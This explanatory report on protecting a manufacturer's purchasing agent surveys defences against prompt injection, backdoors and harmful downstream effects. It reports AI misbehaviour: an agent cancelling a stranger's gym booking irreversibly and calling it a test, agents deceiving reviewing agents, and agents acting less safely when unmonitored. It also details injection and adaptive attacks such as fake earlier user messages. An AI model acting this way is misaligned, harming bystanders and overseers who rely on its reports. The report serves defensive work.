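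Either an injected instruction or an honest invoice could produce these figures. If the amount and account number appear only in the email, the agent can't write the correct call without it. The manufacturer can make the test more informative by also putting the purchase order and the approved supplier record in the context. Deleting an honest email then changes little, because the context still contains the same amount and account number. The manufacturer could also sum the log probabilities of only the account number's tokens, to see which input determined the payee. CausalArmor scores the whole call, so its results don't show how well this refinement would work.

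Deleting one part at a time can miss an influence that comes from two places. If a fraudster sends the same false instruction in two emails, deleting either one leaves the other, so both may look harmless. Deleting groups of parts would reveal the pair, but a context with five parts has 31 possible groups and one with 20 parts has over a million. Deleting everything from one supplier together would take fewer tests. Kim, Parmar and colleagues accept that an attacker might spread an influence thinly, but argue that successful attacks usually contain one decisive passage. That may be true when an instruction is split into pieces, but it doesn't help when the whole instruction is repeated.

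### Cleaning text that outweighs the request

CausalArmor runs the removal test only when the agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending, writing or paying. Tools that only read run without a check. The procedure has five steps:

1. Delete the user's request, then each untrusted tool result in turn. Compute Δ each time and divide it by the number of tokens in the call.
2. Flag every untrusted result S for which Δ_S > Δ_U − τ, where U is the request and τ is a safety margin. The default margin is zero, which flags only text that outweighs the request.
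3. If nothing is flagged, carry out the action.
4. Otherwise, have a second language model rewrite the flagged text, removing instructions and keeping relevant facts.
5. Blank out the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the flagged text, ask it to decide again, and carry out the new action.

In the payment example, the email's 6.0 exceeds the request's 0.3, so CausalArmor would clean the email. The fifth step is there because the agent may already have written that it must follow the attacker's instruction, and would then follow its own note. Average attack success was 0.29% with this step and 1.75% without it.

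Many commercial services don't provide log probabilities for a chosen piece of text, so CausalArmor gets them from a proxy, a smaller open model that scores every version of the context in one batch. The main tests used Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters as the proxy, and smaller proxies let more attacks through.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues tested three models on AgentDojo with three styles of injected text. Attack success ranged from 2.3% to 32.5% without a defence and was at most 0.6% with CausalArmor. Ordinary tasks took 22% to 30% longer. Task success fell from 89.4% to 82.5% for Claude 4 Sonnet and from 92.8% to 86.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, though the researchers describe it as close to that of an undefended agent. Attack success fell from 88.9% to 3.7% on DoomArena, a benchmark in which an attacking model reads the conversation and plants tailored text in a shop's product catalogue. The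 paper doesn't describe this attacker as knowing how the removal test works.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the chance that an attack succeeds during a task:

T × M × e^−(β + γ)

T is the number of steps and M is the number of malicious actions available. β measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action once the hostile text is gone, and γ measures how strongly the cleaned text favours the right action over a malicious one. With six steps, five malicious actions and β + γ = 10, the bound is about 0.14%. The bound holds only if the cleaning works, and the researchers didn't measure γ for each malicious action. So it explains why the method can work, but doesn't guarantee a particular level of safety.

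### Replaying the decision with weaker wording

AttriGuard, which needs no probabilities, reruns the same agent on altered text whenever the agent proposes a tool call and checks whether the call reappears. An auxiliary model rewrites the tool results to make them less commanding, because deleting them would remove facts the agent needs. It turns structured data into plain sentences, and "You should send the report" into a statement that, according to the text, the report should be sent. A stricter setting also removes reasons, so a sentence that calls a payment necessary becomes a claim that the payment is relevant.

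The replay keeps the agent's real earlier actions, which prevents small differences from building up over many steps. A proposed call passes if the replay contains the same call with the same arguments. If only the tool matches, a language model judges whether the call still fits the user's task. AttriGuard blocks calls that fail and tells the agent to continue with the user's task. Calls that pass run with the original data, so the rewriting can't alter an amount or a name.

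He and colleagues tested four models on 882 AgentDojo attacks, after leaving out 62 that fell outside their aims. Attack success was 0% for all four fixed styles of attack. Ordinary task success rose from 57.6% to 67.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell from 59.8% to 54.4% on Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's largest drop was about 20 percentage points, on travel tasks. Some of these tasks need as many as 18 tool calls, and harmless variation in any call can cause a mismatch. The average running time under attack roughly tripled, from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds on Gemini and from 14.2 to 41.2 seconds on Llama.

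The researchers then gave an attacker full knowledge of AttriGuard and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. Attacks succeeded in four cases on Gemini (6.6%) and six on Llama (9.8%). PromptArmor, which had also stopped every fixed attack in this sample on Gemini, failed in 29.5% of cases. Raising the limit to 500 attempts on Gemini produced no more successes against AttriGuard, but with only 61 cases, the true success rate could still be as high as about 16%.

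All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. The agent could see this as a sensible part of its task, so the attacker only had to mention that the site had more information, without giving any instruction that the rewriting could weaken.

### False facts

This weakness matters more for a purchasing agent than the low success rates suggest. Fraudsters can send an ordinary-looking invoice with their own account number, without giving the agent any instruction. AttriGuard's rewriting preserves facts, so the replay would contain the same account number and AttriGuard would allow the payment. CausalArmor might flag the email, but its cleaning model keeps relevant facts, and CausalArmor doesn't test the new payment before carrying it out. These are predictions from the two algorithms, not test results. He and colleagues do exclude cases in which the user lets outside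 content fully determine a critical argument.

For payments, the flag is therefore more useful than the automatic repair. The manufacturer should hold a flagged payment for a decision and not let the agent retry with the same account number.

### Repeated runs and a baseline

A removal test can also mislead when removing the input changes nothing because the agent would have done the same thing anyway. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, measured this on 160 customer-service and office tasks in which an agent could usefully look up either A or B first. Some runs included a written plan that put A first, some a written plan that put B first, and some no plan.

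On the retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna chose A in 90.89% of runs with the A plan, 84.90% with no plan and 0.26% with the B plan. Deleting the A plan lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points because the agent already favoured A without a plan, but replacing it with the B plan lowered the rate by more than 90 points. Someone who tested only by deletion might therefore have wrongly concluded that plans hardly affect this agent.

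If a note tells the purchasing agent to pay the account in the supplier record, deleting the note may change nothing, because the agent does this by default. But a different note in its place might redirect every payment. The manufacturer should therefore replace inputs as well as delete them. It could, for example, change the account number in an email to a dummy one and run the agent again with payments switched off. If the proposed payment now goes to the dummy account, the email determines the payee.

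The baseline depends on how the information is presented. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues reversed the order of records in an account list. Without a plan, this alone lowered the share of runs that chose A by 63 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. A tester who deletes an email also changes the position of whatever follows it, so part of the measured effect may come from the new layout. Replacing the email with neutral text of similar length would probably reduce this problem.

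Results can also differ by chance. When Li and colleagues ran identical inputs twice, the outcomes differed in 0% to 18% of pairs, depending on the model, the plan and the type of task. If 5% of replays showed a harmless difference, a payment with six tool calls, each replayed once, would have about a 26% chance of at least one false mismatch. AttriGuard's tolerant matching is meant to reduce this risk, but a firm that builds its own test should repeat any run that shows a difference.

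A few dozen repeated runs can also stand in for log probabilities when the aim is to find an input that dominates the decision, but they are too few to measure a weak influence. In the payment example, 20 runs with everything in place would propose the payment about 18 times. Without the email, 20 runs would probably never propose it, which would show that the probability of a proposal is below about 15% and that Δ is at least 1.8. Without the request, about 13 of the 20 runs would propose it, and chance could easily explain the difference between 13 and 18.

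### Restricting data by its origin

Every input may influence a language model's output, and it is hard to measure how much. The system in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) therefore records where data came from and restricts what untrusted data may cause, instead of trying to measure influence.

Prompt Flow Integrity divides the agent in two. A trusted agent holds the user's permissions but doesn't see untrusted text unless the user approves it. A restricted agent reads that text but by default can't use any tools. When a tool returns a supplier's email, the software stores the email and gives the trusted agent a placeholder such as #DATA0. The trusted agent can ask the restricted one to extract the account number and receives the answer as another placeholder. The software treats this answer as coming from every source the restricted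 agent read, since any of them might have affected it.

Before a tool call runs, a fixed rule checks its arguments for placeholders. If it finds one, and the restricted agent would not be allowed to make that call, the user has to approve it. Another rule requires approval before the trusted agent follows instructions found in untrusted text. A payment to an account number from an email would therefore always cause an alert showing the number and its source, however the attacker worded the email. A payment to the account in the supplier record would go ahead without an alert, provided the firm had marked that record as trusted.

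Kim, Choi and Lee measured how often agents completed their tasks while resisting attacks. This rate rose from 27.8% to 55.7% on AgentDojo and from 2.6% to 67.8% on a benchmark of operating-system tasks, and no attacks succeeded. The main drawback is the number of approvals users must give. Under the strictest settings, even a final answer that contains outside data triggers an alert. Users can save time by trusting a source permanently, but this also lets through whatever an attacker later puts there.

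CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, also separates instructions from data, and plans the agent's steps without looking at outside content. When He and colleagues tested it alongside their own competing system, AttriGuard, no attacks on CaMeL succeeded. But on Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL completed only 38.0% of ordinary tasks and took 165 seconds on average, compared with 57.6% and 11.5 seconds for the undefended agent. The loss might be smaller for invoices, since a firm knows the steps of a payment in advance, which it often doesn't in a conversation or a travel booking.

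For the manufacturer, restricting data by origin seems the better main defence against false account numbers. It covers facts as well as instructions and gives the same result on every run. Removal tests are more useful for assistants with varied work, where fixed restrictions would block too much.

### Four faults compared

All of these systems were designed to stop attacks through outside content. He et al. explicitly exclude changes to the user's request, the model's weights and the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. The table below is therefore inferred from how each method works, not from tests. In each case, the agent proposes to pay a wrong account number that comes from its own weights.

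| Fault | CausalArmor | AttriGuard | Prompt Flow Integrity and CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in an email | Probably misses it, because the proxy lacks the backdoor | Catches it only if the rewriting breaks the trigger | Stop it, because the model that plans payments doesn't read the email |
| Trigger in the date | Misses it if the date is in the system prompt, which it never deletes | Misses it, because the rewriting leaves the date intact | Miss it if the planning model knows the date |
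| Trigger in the trusted request | Misses it, because the request appears to support the payment | Misses it, because the replay uses the same request | Miss it, because they trust the request |
| Drift in the weights | Misses it, because no deletion changes the account number | Misses it, because the replay uses the same weights | Miss it, because they trust the planning model's own output |

CausalArmor would probably fail on the email trigger because it measures influence with a proxy model. A proxy is a good substitute for the agent when an injected instruction would influence most models similarly, but a backdoor is specific to one model. A proxy without the backdoor would give the strange payment a low probability with or without the email, so deleting the email would hardly change that probability. The agent's own probability of making the payment would drop sharply. A firm concerned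 about backdoors should therefore run removal tests on the agent itself, even if this requires repeated runs.

The manufacturer could also test the date's influence by rerunning the same task with an earlier date. One such rerun would have exposed nearly every malicious command from the *Sleeper Cell* model, which rarely misbehaved before its trigger date. However, the tester has to suspect that the date matters and choose one on the other side of the trigger.

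A trigger in the request is harder to isolate. Deleting the whole request stops the payment, which CausalArmor counts as evidence that the user wanted it. Deleting one sentence at a time or rewording the request might reveal a harmless-looking phrase that changes the payee. If the purchasing system writes every request from the same template, an attacker has few places to put such a phrase, though the supplier's name may be one of them.

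If the agent's weights have drifted, deleting the request may stop the payment, but no deletion changes the account number. That could be a warning, because a payee that depends on none of the inputs must come from the model. CausalArmor doesn't use this signal, and it never raises an alarm based only on weak support from the request, since an honest but confused agent can show the same pattern. Comparing the proposed account number with the approved supplier record would catch the error in all four cases without a removal test. Neither method would catch drift in the agent's judgement, such as a growing tendency to pay approved suppliers for goods that haven't arrived.

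### Claims that an agent can't verify

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that separating instructions from data can't fully solve prompt injection. In their example, an email asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The agent should act on the request only if the approval is real, but the email may look the same either way.

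The proof compares an honest case and an attack that look identical to the agent. If the agent acts with probability p, it carries out the attack with probability p and wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − p. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. Suppose a supplier writes that it has changed banks, and the agent has no way to check. An agent that pays the new account only 10% of the time still pays 10% of convincing fraudsters and wrongly refuses 90% of honest suppliers.

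The researchers also tested an email assistant whose user had asked only for tasks such as a summary. An attacking model rewrote each email up to 15 times, in three separate attempts, to make the assistant send a reply that the user hadn't authorised. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common trick was to quote a fake earlier message from the user. The rewritten emails worked on three other models in 63% to 93% of cases. The assistant had instructions to send email whenever it judged this appropriate, without asking the user, so the result may not carry over to an agent that has to ask.

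Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian stress that the proof applies only while the two cases look the same, and verification can tell them apart. For example, the manufacturer can call the supplier on a number it already has. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian answer that each kind of check covers only some claims, while attackers can keep inventing new ones. Their answer is persuasive for a general assistant, which might have to act on almost any claim. It is less persuasive for a purchasing agent, because a payment depends on a few facts (the order, the delivery, the amount and the account) that the firm can check.

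Another reply is that a deceived model does harm only if the surrounding software allows it. A fake user message in an email is still email content, however convincing it is, so Prompt Flow Integrity should ask for approval before the agent acts on it. It would also ask about genuine approvals sent by email, so the trade-off remains, but the decision now goes to a person, who can phone to check. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested injection classifiers, which did little better than chance, and a model trained to resist injection. They didn't test Prompt Flow Integrity, CausalArmor or AttriGuard.

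Clear limits also helped in a separate test, where a colleague's email combined a permitted request with one to contact an outsider without permission. Claude Sonnet 4.6 contacted the outsider in 6% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. After the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two.

### What a source check requires

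A removal test needs log probabilities from the agent or a proxy, or else enough repeated runs. Testing payments takes little computing. If the context holds the request and five untrusted tool results, CausalArmor scores seven versions: the original, one without the request, and five that each lack one result. Ten payments a day would require 70 scorings. AttriGuard replays every step that includes a tool call, so the computing it needs grows with all 200 of the agent's daily tasks.

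The software also has to keep the context divided by source. Many agent programs join the request, emails and records into one long text, after which nobody can cleanly delete a single email. Memory makes this harder because the agent's note about a "new account for large invoices" repeats an email's claim without its source. A removal test would then trace the payment to the agent's own memory, which looks harmless. The note has to carry the email's source label, as does any message the agent sends to another agent. Prompt Flow Integrity's rule that an answer inherits the origins of everything the restricted agent read would achieve this if the firm also applied it to stored notes.

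Finally, someone has to decide which sources to trust. Kim, Choi and Lee treat all tool results as untrusted by default and let tool developers and users make exceptions. The supplier record is an obvious exception, but it should be trusted only if an unverified email can't lead to a change in it. Once a fraudster's account number is in the record, a removal test will trace the next payment to a trusted source. The manufacturer should therefore control changes to supplier records at least as strictly as payments.

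## Estimating what an output will change

A source check can show that an account number came from a trusted record, but the downstream check has to estimate what effect the output will have. Tool calls, such as payments, change a system directly, while reports, code, recommendations and messages change what a person or another agent does next.

Permissions can't stop harm done through text, such as a false summary of the morning's email, because the agent is allowed to save the summary whether it is true or false. The agent's permissions also don't limit code that someone else runs. If the agent writes a script for importing invoices and the IT department runs it every night, the script has the department's permissions, which may be much broader than the agent's.

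### Outputs that other agents trust

In the procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an agent's excessive access causes the damage, but other agents in the organisation also come to rely on its outputs over time and implicitly trust its actions. Removing the excess access would leave this trust in place. If the agent could write to only one field of a supplier record, it couldn't alter a contract, but every agent that read the field would still rely on what it wrote there.

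Such a failure can start without an attacker. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a small flaw makes several agents hand unclear tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false outputs, which others accept as true. The agencies also warn that when several agents contribute to a payment, it is hard to work out afterwards which of them caused an error. This difficulty is a good reason to map in advance who relies on an output.

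### Rating the consequences

Two published frameworks suggest what to look for. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents respond to risk, varies six factors: how harmful the action is in itself, how many people or things it affects, how vulnerable they are, how much else depends on them, whether anyone can review the action first, and whether anyone can restore what it changed. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* uses three: stakes, reversibility and affordances. Affordances are what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or keeping memories between sessions.

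The manufacturer could combine them into a procedure with five steps:

1. List everyone and everything that will receive the output, and what each will do because of it.
2. Rate the severity of a mistake for each of them, and rate it higher if they are vulnerable.
3. Establish who could reverse the effect, and until when.
4. Count the people, records or decisions affected.
5. Estimate the chance that someone will intercept a mistake before it takes effect.

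If an agent has lasting memory, the list in the first step should also include the agent's own later work, which the output may shape.

Suppose the purchasing agent proposes two outputs. One is a €180 payment to a courier. The other lowers a supplier's quality rating from 74 to 66. A sourcing agent leaves any supplier rated below 70 off its shortlists, and this supplier would otherwise win 40 contracts a year, worth €50,000 each. The next-best supplier charges 3% more.

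| | €180 payment | Rating lowered from 74 to 66 |
|---|---|---|
| What it reaches | The courier's account and the ledger | The supplier record, the sourcing agent, the buyers and the supplier |
| Severity | At most €180 | €1,500 per contract for the manufacturer, and lost sales for the supplier |
| Reversibility | The bank may refuse to recall it, but the courier can refund it | A clerk can restore the rating in seconds, but not undo signed contracts |
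| Number affected | One payment | 40 contracts a year |
| Chance of interception | Low before payment, high when accounts staff check the month's bills | Low, because buyers never see the suppliers left off a shortlist |

The payment could cost the manufacturer €180 and the rating €60,000 a year. A permission system would probably restrict the payment more, because it needs the closely guarded transfer tool, while the rating needs only permission to edit one field. Labels based on the type of task have the same weakness. The Partnership on AI tables list financial transactions as irreversible and summarising content as low-stakes. A supplier rating is essentially a summary of past deliveries, but its stakes depend on who uses it.

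The expected cost of a mistake is

H = Σ (1 − c) × h

summed over every decision that relies on the output. Here h is the harm from one decision that nobody can reverse, and c is the chance that someone catches the mistake before that decision takes effect.

The chance of interception is the hardest part to estimate, because the decisions are rarely independent. Suppose a buyer has a fresh 50% chance at each contract of noticing the wrong rating and correcting it for good. On average, about one contract goes wrong, which costs €1,500. But if there is a 50% chance that the buyer never questions ratings, and otherwise the buyer corrects the mistake at once, the average is 20 contracts and €30,000. The manufacturer should therefore find out whether later reviewers see new evidence or only the same number.

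### A stranger on a waiting list

In August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported a case in which an agent harmed someone who had no connection with it or its user. A man had asked his agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude through the open-source program OpenClaw, to book popular gym classes. He was fourth on the waiting list for one class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. In messages quoted in The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent told him that it had cancelled the booking of the person in first place as a test, so he was now third.

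He told the agent to undo the change, but it couldn't. The booking system checked a user's identity before making a reservation or adding someone to a waiting list, but not before cancelling. The stranger could rejoin only at the back of the list, and nobody appears to have told them what had happened.

Some details are uncertain. A1.ro's *Un agent AI a spart sistemul unei săli de sport*, which relays a BBC report, dates the incident to April and adds that the user has since deleted his blog post about it. The booking software company declined to discuss specific security matters with ABC. Accounts disagree about the order of events. In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agent cancels the booking after the user asks to move up, whereas The Next Web puts the cancellation before he asked. The order affects how much blame the user deserves but does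 not change the harm to the stranger.

In this case, whether the action was reversible depended on who was trying to reverse it. The gym's staff could presumably have restored the stranger's place, but the agent and its user couldn't. Before rating an action as reversible, the manufacturer should check that someone within reach has permission to undo it. The agent was also doing a scheduling task, which is in the low-stakes row of the Partnership on AI table.

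A firm's own accounts would also leave out harm to outsiders. In the rating example, the manufacturer loses €60,000 a year, but the supplier loses €2 million in sales and may never learn why. A check that counted only the manufacturer's losses would understate the harm about 30-fold, or by less if the supplier's harm is measured in lost profit rather than lost sales. In a statement on the gym case, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises having a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where the agent may deal with other users or outside services.

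### Previews and dry runs

IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that the agent later admitted it should have tested the cancellation before making it for real. But the agent had already described the cancellation as a test, and it ran that test on the live system. The software around the agent, not the agent's description, has to determine whether an action is a dry run.

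The enforcement point can run the exact tool call that the agent proposes on a copy of the firm's records and list every difference. A preview of the rating change would show one altered field. Ordinary software can do this without running the model again, so an agent that behaves well when it recognises a test cannot change its behaviour for the preview. The firm must then carry out the same call that it previewed, repeating the preview first if the records have changed since.

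Dry runs are harder when the action affects somebody else's system. The gym's users had no copy of its booking system to practise on, and a bank won't usually give its customers a copy of the payment network. A preview also shows only the first effect. The rating preview shows the single altered field but not the 40 contracts that depend on it.

The manufacturer could test the estimate of 40 lost contracts a year by replaying past decisions. It could take the last 10 contracts that this supplier won, give the sourcing agent the old rating and then the new one, and compare the shortlists. If the supplier drops off all 10 with the new rating, the estimate is about right. If it drops off only two, because the sourcing agent makes exceptions for specialised parts, the estimate is five times too high. The sourcing agent would need to run without access to live tools so that it doesn't send real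 requests to suppliers.

People's responses are harder to reproduce in a test, because a buyer who knows that a decision is hypothetical may check the rating more carefully than they would on a busy afternoon. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend testing agents in isolated environments and keeping the means to restore earlier, known-good behaviour. But restoring an earlier version of the purchasing agent wouldn't cancel any contracts that buyers had signed because of its ratings.

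### Ranking the agents in a workflow

A firm with many agents can't examine every output this closely, so it needs to know which agents matter most. *CAIR* (Giloni, Picardi and colleagues, 2025) measures this by experiment. It looks at the effects of an agent's output, while a removal test on the agent's context traces the output back to its inputs.

CAIR starts with a few typical requests and runs the whole workflow once for each. It then returns to each agent's output in turn, has a language model replace it with one that is as different as possible but still plausible, and reruns everything that follows. To compare two texts, it turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures the distance between them. The change in the result is

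OC = FOC − AF × AOC

FOC is the distance between the old and new final outputs, and AOC is the distance between the agent's old and new outputs. AF is the share of the workflow's steps still to run, counting the altered one. The subtraction is meant to keep an agent from scoring highly only because the replacement text was very different. CAIR then adds a second measure, WC, for changes in which agents run and in what order. In the main tests,

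score = 0.6 × OC + 0.4 × WC

Suppose four agents handle a purchase in sequence and CAIR alters the output of the second, so AF is 3/4. If AOC is 0.4 and FOC is 0.6, OC is 0.3. If the same agents still run in the same order, WC is zero and the score is 0.18.

When a new request arrives, CAIR finds the most similar typical request and reuses its ranking instead of repeating the experiment. This adds very little delay.

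Giloni and colleagues built 30 workflows with 230 functions in total. They had no established ranking to compare CAIR's with, so they used a slower method as a proxy for the true ranking. It records 150 runs of each function and fits a statistical model to estimate how much each agent contributes. CAIR ranked the same agent first as the slower method in 76.1% of cases, but reproduced the whole ranking in only 29.3%.

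The average hides large differences between types of workflow. The table shows how often each method picked the same top agent as the stand-in. Eigenvector centrality is a simple measure of how well connected an agent is, calculated from a diagram of the workflow.

| Type of workflow | CAIR | Eigenvector centrality | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chain of agents | 35.0% | 48.0% | 19.0% |
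| One agent directs all the others | 100% | 100% | 16.8% |
| One agent chooses between fixed chains | 93.3% | 0% | 11.9% |
| All | 76.1% | 49.3% | 15.9% |

CAIR is clearly useful for workflows that branch. Where one agent directs the others, the diagram alone identifies the top agent, and for fixed chains the simpler measure did better. Invoice processing is usually a fixed chain, so the manufacturer might gain little from CAIR there. The stand-in is also an imperfect standard, since people more often preferred CAIR's rankings when the two methods disagreed.

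In a test on nine workflows, the researchers applied filters for toxic language only to the top-ranked half of the agents. This cut the delay by 27.7% compared with filtering every agent, but made the filtering 4.8% less effective. Where one agent directed the others, the filtering was 13.2% less effective.

The experiments take time because testing a workflow with J agent steps requires running about J(J + 1)/2 steps for each typical request. A six-step workflow requires 21, which takes under six minutes at the speed Giloni and colleagues observed. They estimate about a week for 15 requests with 70 steps each.

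CAIR measures how much the wording of the final output changes, not how much harm the change could do. It might score two payment orders as nearly identical when they differ only in the account number. It also ranks agents by their usual influence on the workflow, so the ranking can't show that this morning's supplier rating is wrong. The manufacturer could use the ranking to choose which agents to examine, and then replace the text comparison with a measure of its own, such as the amount paid or the supplier selected.

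### Agents that try to influence other agents

CAIR replaces an agent's output with a plausible alternative, but a backdoored agent might write whatever is most likely to sway its reader. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents can do this in five simulated workplaces. In three of them, one agent asked another to approve something that broke the rules: a plan that violated a data-protection policy, code with a security flaw, or a report that departed from its registered method. The reviewing agent could read the relevant documents. In the other two, a pair of agents negotiated a meeting time or worked side by side on AI safety research.

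The researchers compared runs in which they told the first agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion with runs in which they gave it no such instruction. In the first four workplaces, they ran each combination of models and scenario 100 times per condition, which produced over 52,000 usable transcripts.

Instructing the agent to deceive raised the approval rate by an average of 31.2 percentage points across the three review tasks, compared with 18.9 points for persuasion and 5.7 for coercion. In the meeting negotiations, the agent got its preferred time in 2.7% of ordinary runs and 69.7% of runs with deception. In the research setting, where the researchers tested only persuasion, it increased how often an agent shifted its colleague's work in an unproductive direction by 21.4 percentage points.

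Some of the increase in approvals arose because the first agent could keep arguing after a rejection, whereas ordinary runs ended at the reviewer's first decision. The categories also overlap, because 57% of the persuasion transcripts from the review tasks contained a false claim, although the instructions forbade inventing facts. The agents were told to influence each other, so the figures measure their ability to do so and are little evidence of how often they would do it unprompted. Ability is the relevant quantity here because someone who builds a backdoor can supply the motive.

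The reviewers resisted open pressure much better than false information. When they rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time. But in code review, many approvals relied on claims that the first agent had no way of knowing were true, such as which traffic would reach the software. The reviewer repeated these claims as fact.

Suppose the manufacturer's approvals agent normally passes 10% of unjustified requests. If deception added 31 percentage points, it would pass 41%, and the chance of catching an unjustified request would fall from 90% to 59%. The effect varied widely between models and tasks, so the real increase could be larger or smaller. Smith and colleagues also studied only pairs of agents, so their results don't show how a false claim spreads through a longer chain. The manufacturer should give the approvals agent its own access to delivery and order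 records, and treat it as a weak check wherever it can rely only on what the purchasing agent tells it.

### Effects that build up slowly

Some harm doesn't show in any single output. If a drifting agent lowers a supplier's rating by one point a month from 74, each change looks like ordinary variation. In the fifth month the rating falls below 70, and the sourcing agent stops shortlisting the supplier. A reviewer who looks only at that month's output sees a change of one point.

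A rating can also produce the evidence that seems to justify it. Suppose a supplier's rating depends on the share of its deliveries that arrived on time last quarter. With 50 deliveries, one late arrival leaves the supplier at 98%. If a wrongly low rating has cut its orders to five deliveries, one late arrival leaves it at 80%. Both figures are accurate, so checking them against the delivery records would find no error.

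Buyers may also stop looking at the delivery records after finding the ratings reliable for a year, so a first-month estimate of how many errors they catch would become too optimistic. The Partnership on AI report recommends checks across steps as well as before and during each action. For slow effects, it is more useful to compare results over months. Once a quarter, the manufacturer could have a buyer rate a few suppliers from the delivery records, without seeing the agent's ratings, and then compare the buyer's ratings with the agent's. It could also insert a few deliberately wrong ratings into practice cases and count how many the buyers catch.

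Another approach would be to award some contracts without using the ratings and compare the outcomes. Doing this for a tenth of this supplier's 40 contracts would give only four a year, too few to detect a 3% price difference. A firm that signs thousands of similar contracts could learn more this way.

### Who supplies the facts

An agent knows what it is about to do, but if it is backdoored, its own account of the consequences is no more trustworthy than its account in a source check. Even without a backdoor, agents are unreliable at acting on risks. Shang and colleagues took 157 records of agents at work in which ordinary use had led to danger, and changed one factor at a time. In one record, a user asks the agent to shut down a computer at midnight, and the researchers changed the program running on it from a video editor to an intensive-care monitor. They stopped each record just before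 a critical decision and had 20 models supply the next thought and action, in 1,249 cases in total.

Leading models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases when they could do the task safely as requested. When they couldn't, and needed to stop, ask or suggest something else, the rate was 27% to 40%, compared with 58% to 83% for general open-weight models. Even when the small model Llama 3.1 8B stated the risk and its likely consequences, about half of its actions were unsafe.

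The agents became less safe when nobody could review their actions. Of the 86 responses that were safe in the original scenario, 45 (52.3%) became unsafe. We therefore can't rely on an agent to become more cautious when nobody is watching, which is when caution matters most. Part of this effect may come from how the scenario was changed. In Shang and colleagues' example, the user becomes unavailable but also authorises the agent in advance to share customers' personal data, which an agent could reasonably read as permission. Three language models judged the actions, and a similar five-model panel agreed with people on safety in 79% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little.

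The facts should come from people and systems that the agent can't influence. For the supplier rating, the database's access log shows which agents and staff read the field, and the head of purchasing knows how they use it. Finance knows when the bank will recall a payment. The log won't show who uses ratings that a buyer has copied into a spreadsheet, so someone also has to ask. Most of this work is needed only once for each kind of output, with a review whenever a new agent or department starts to use it. Software can then fill in the amount, the supplier and the number of open contracts from the firm's own records before the output goes to whoever decides whether to approve it.

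A separate model could help find consequences that the staff have overlooked, provided it works from those records and not from the purchasing agent's explanation. The purchasing agent can also comment, but its comments may only raise a risk rating, never lower it. For example, a buyer should look into its warning that a supplier is the only source of a certain part, but staff should rely on the access log if it claims that nobody uses the ratings any more.

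## Deciding whether a high-stakes action goes ahead

After the firm's own systems supply the facts about a proposed action, something must decide from those facts whether the enforcement point sends the request.

### From proposal to credential

For the purchasing agent, the two safeguards fit into one sequence:

1. The agent proposes an action by writing a tool call. The enforcement point copies the exact call and refuses it if it falls outside the task grant.
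2. Software looks for the action on the firm's list of high-stakes actions. If it isn't there, it goes ahead under the grant alone.
3. The source check establishes where the payee, the amount and the other important arguments came from.
4. The downstream check establishes what the firm and others could lose, who could reverse the action, and until when.
5. A fixed rule turns the two results into one of five outcomes.
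6. If the outcome allows the action, the enforcement point obtains a credential that works once, for that payee and amount, and sends the copied call.

No usable credential exists before the last step, so if one of the checks crashes, the payment doesn't go out. The firm can also run the quick checks first. Comparing an account number with the supplier record takes milliseconds, so the firm can reserve the repeated runs of a removal test for payments that pass the comparison.

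The five outcomes are:

- **Proceed.** The action runs as proposed.
- **Proceed with tighter limits.** The action runs in a smaller, later or more reversible form.
- **Obtain a second opinion.** Another model or program examines the evidence, and the rule then runs again.
- **Ask a person.** A named member of staff decides.
- **Refuse.** The action doesn't run, and the agent can't obtain approval by asking again.

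The table applies them to the purchasing agent. If two rows fit the same action, the stricter outcome applies.

| Proposed action | Source check | Downstream check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a courier €180 | The account matches the approved record | Small loss, which the courier can refund | Proceed |
| Pay a supplier €48,000 | The account, order and delivery all match | Large sum, but a known supplier can refund it | Proceed with tighter limits: schedule the transfer for the due date, so that staff can cancel it |
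| Lower a supplier's rating from 74 to 66 | The agent cites delivery records | 40 contracts a year depend on the rating | Obtain a second opinion: recalculate the rating from the records |
| Pay a supplier €48,000 | The account matches the record, but someone changed the record last week | Probably unrecoverable if the change was fraudulent | Ask a person, who phones the supplier on the old number |
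| Pay a supplier €48,000 | The account appears only in this morning's email | Probably unrecoverable | Refuse, and have a clerk check the new details as a separate task |
| Pay a supplier €48,000 | The account appears in none of the inputs | Probably unrecoverable | Refuse, and suspend the agent's payments |

### False alarms

Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 high-stakes actions, of which 10 are bad. The checks catch 90% of the bad actions and wrongly flag 2% of the good ones. They flag 9 bad actions and about 200 good ones (9,990 × 0.02). Only 4.3% of the roughly 209 flagged actions are bad, and the checks miss one bad action.

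Better detection would hardly change this ratio, because catching every bad action would add only one real alarm. Halving the rate of false flags would help more, cutting the total to about 109 alarms and nearly doubling the share that are real, to 8.3%.

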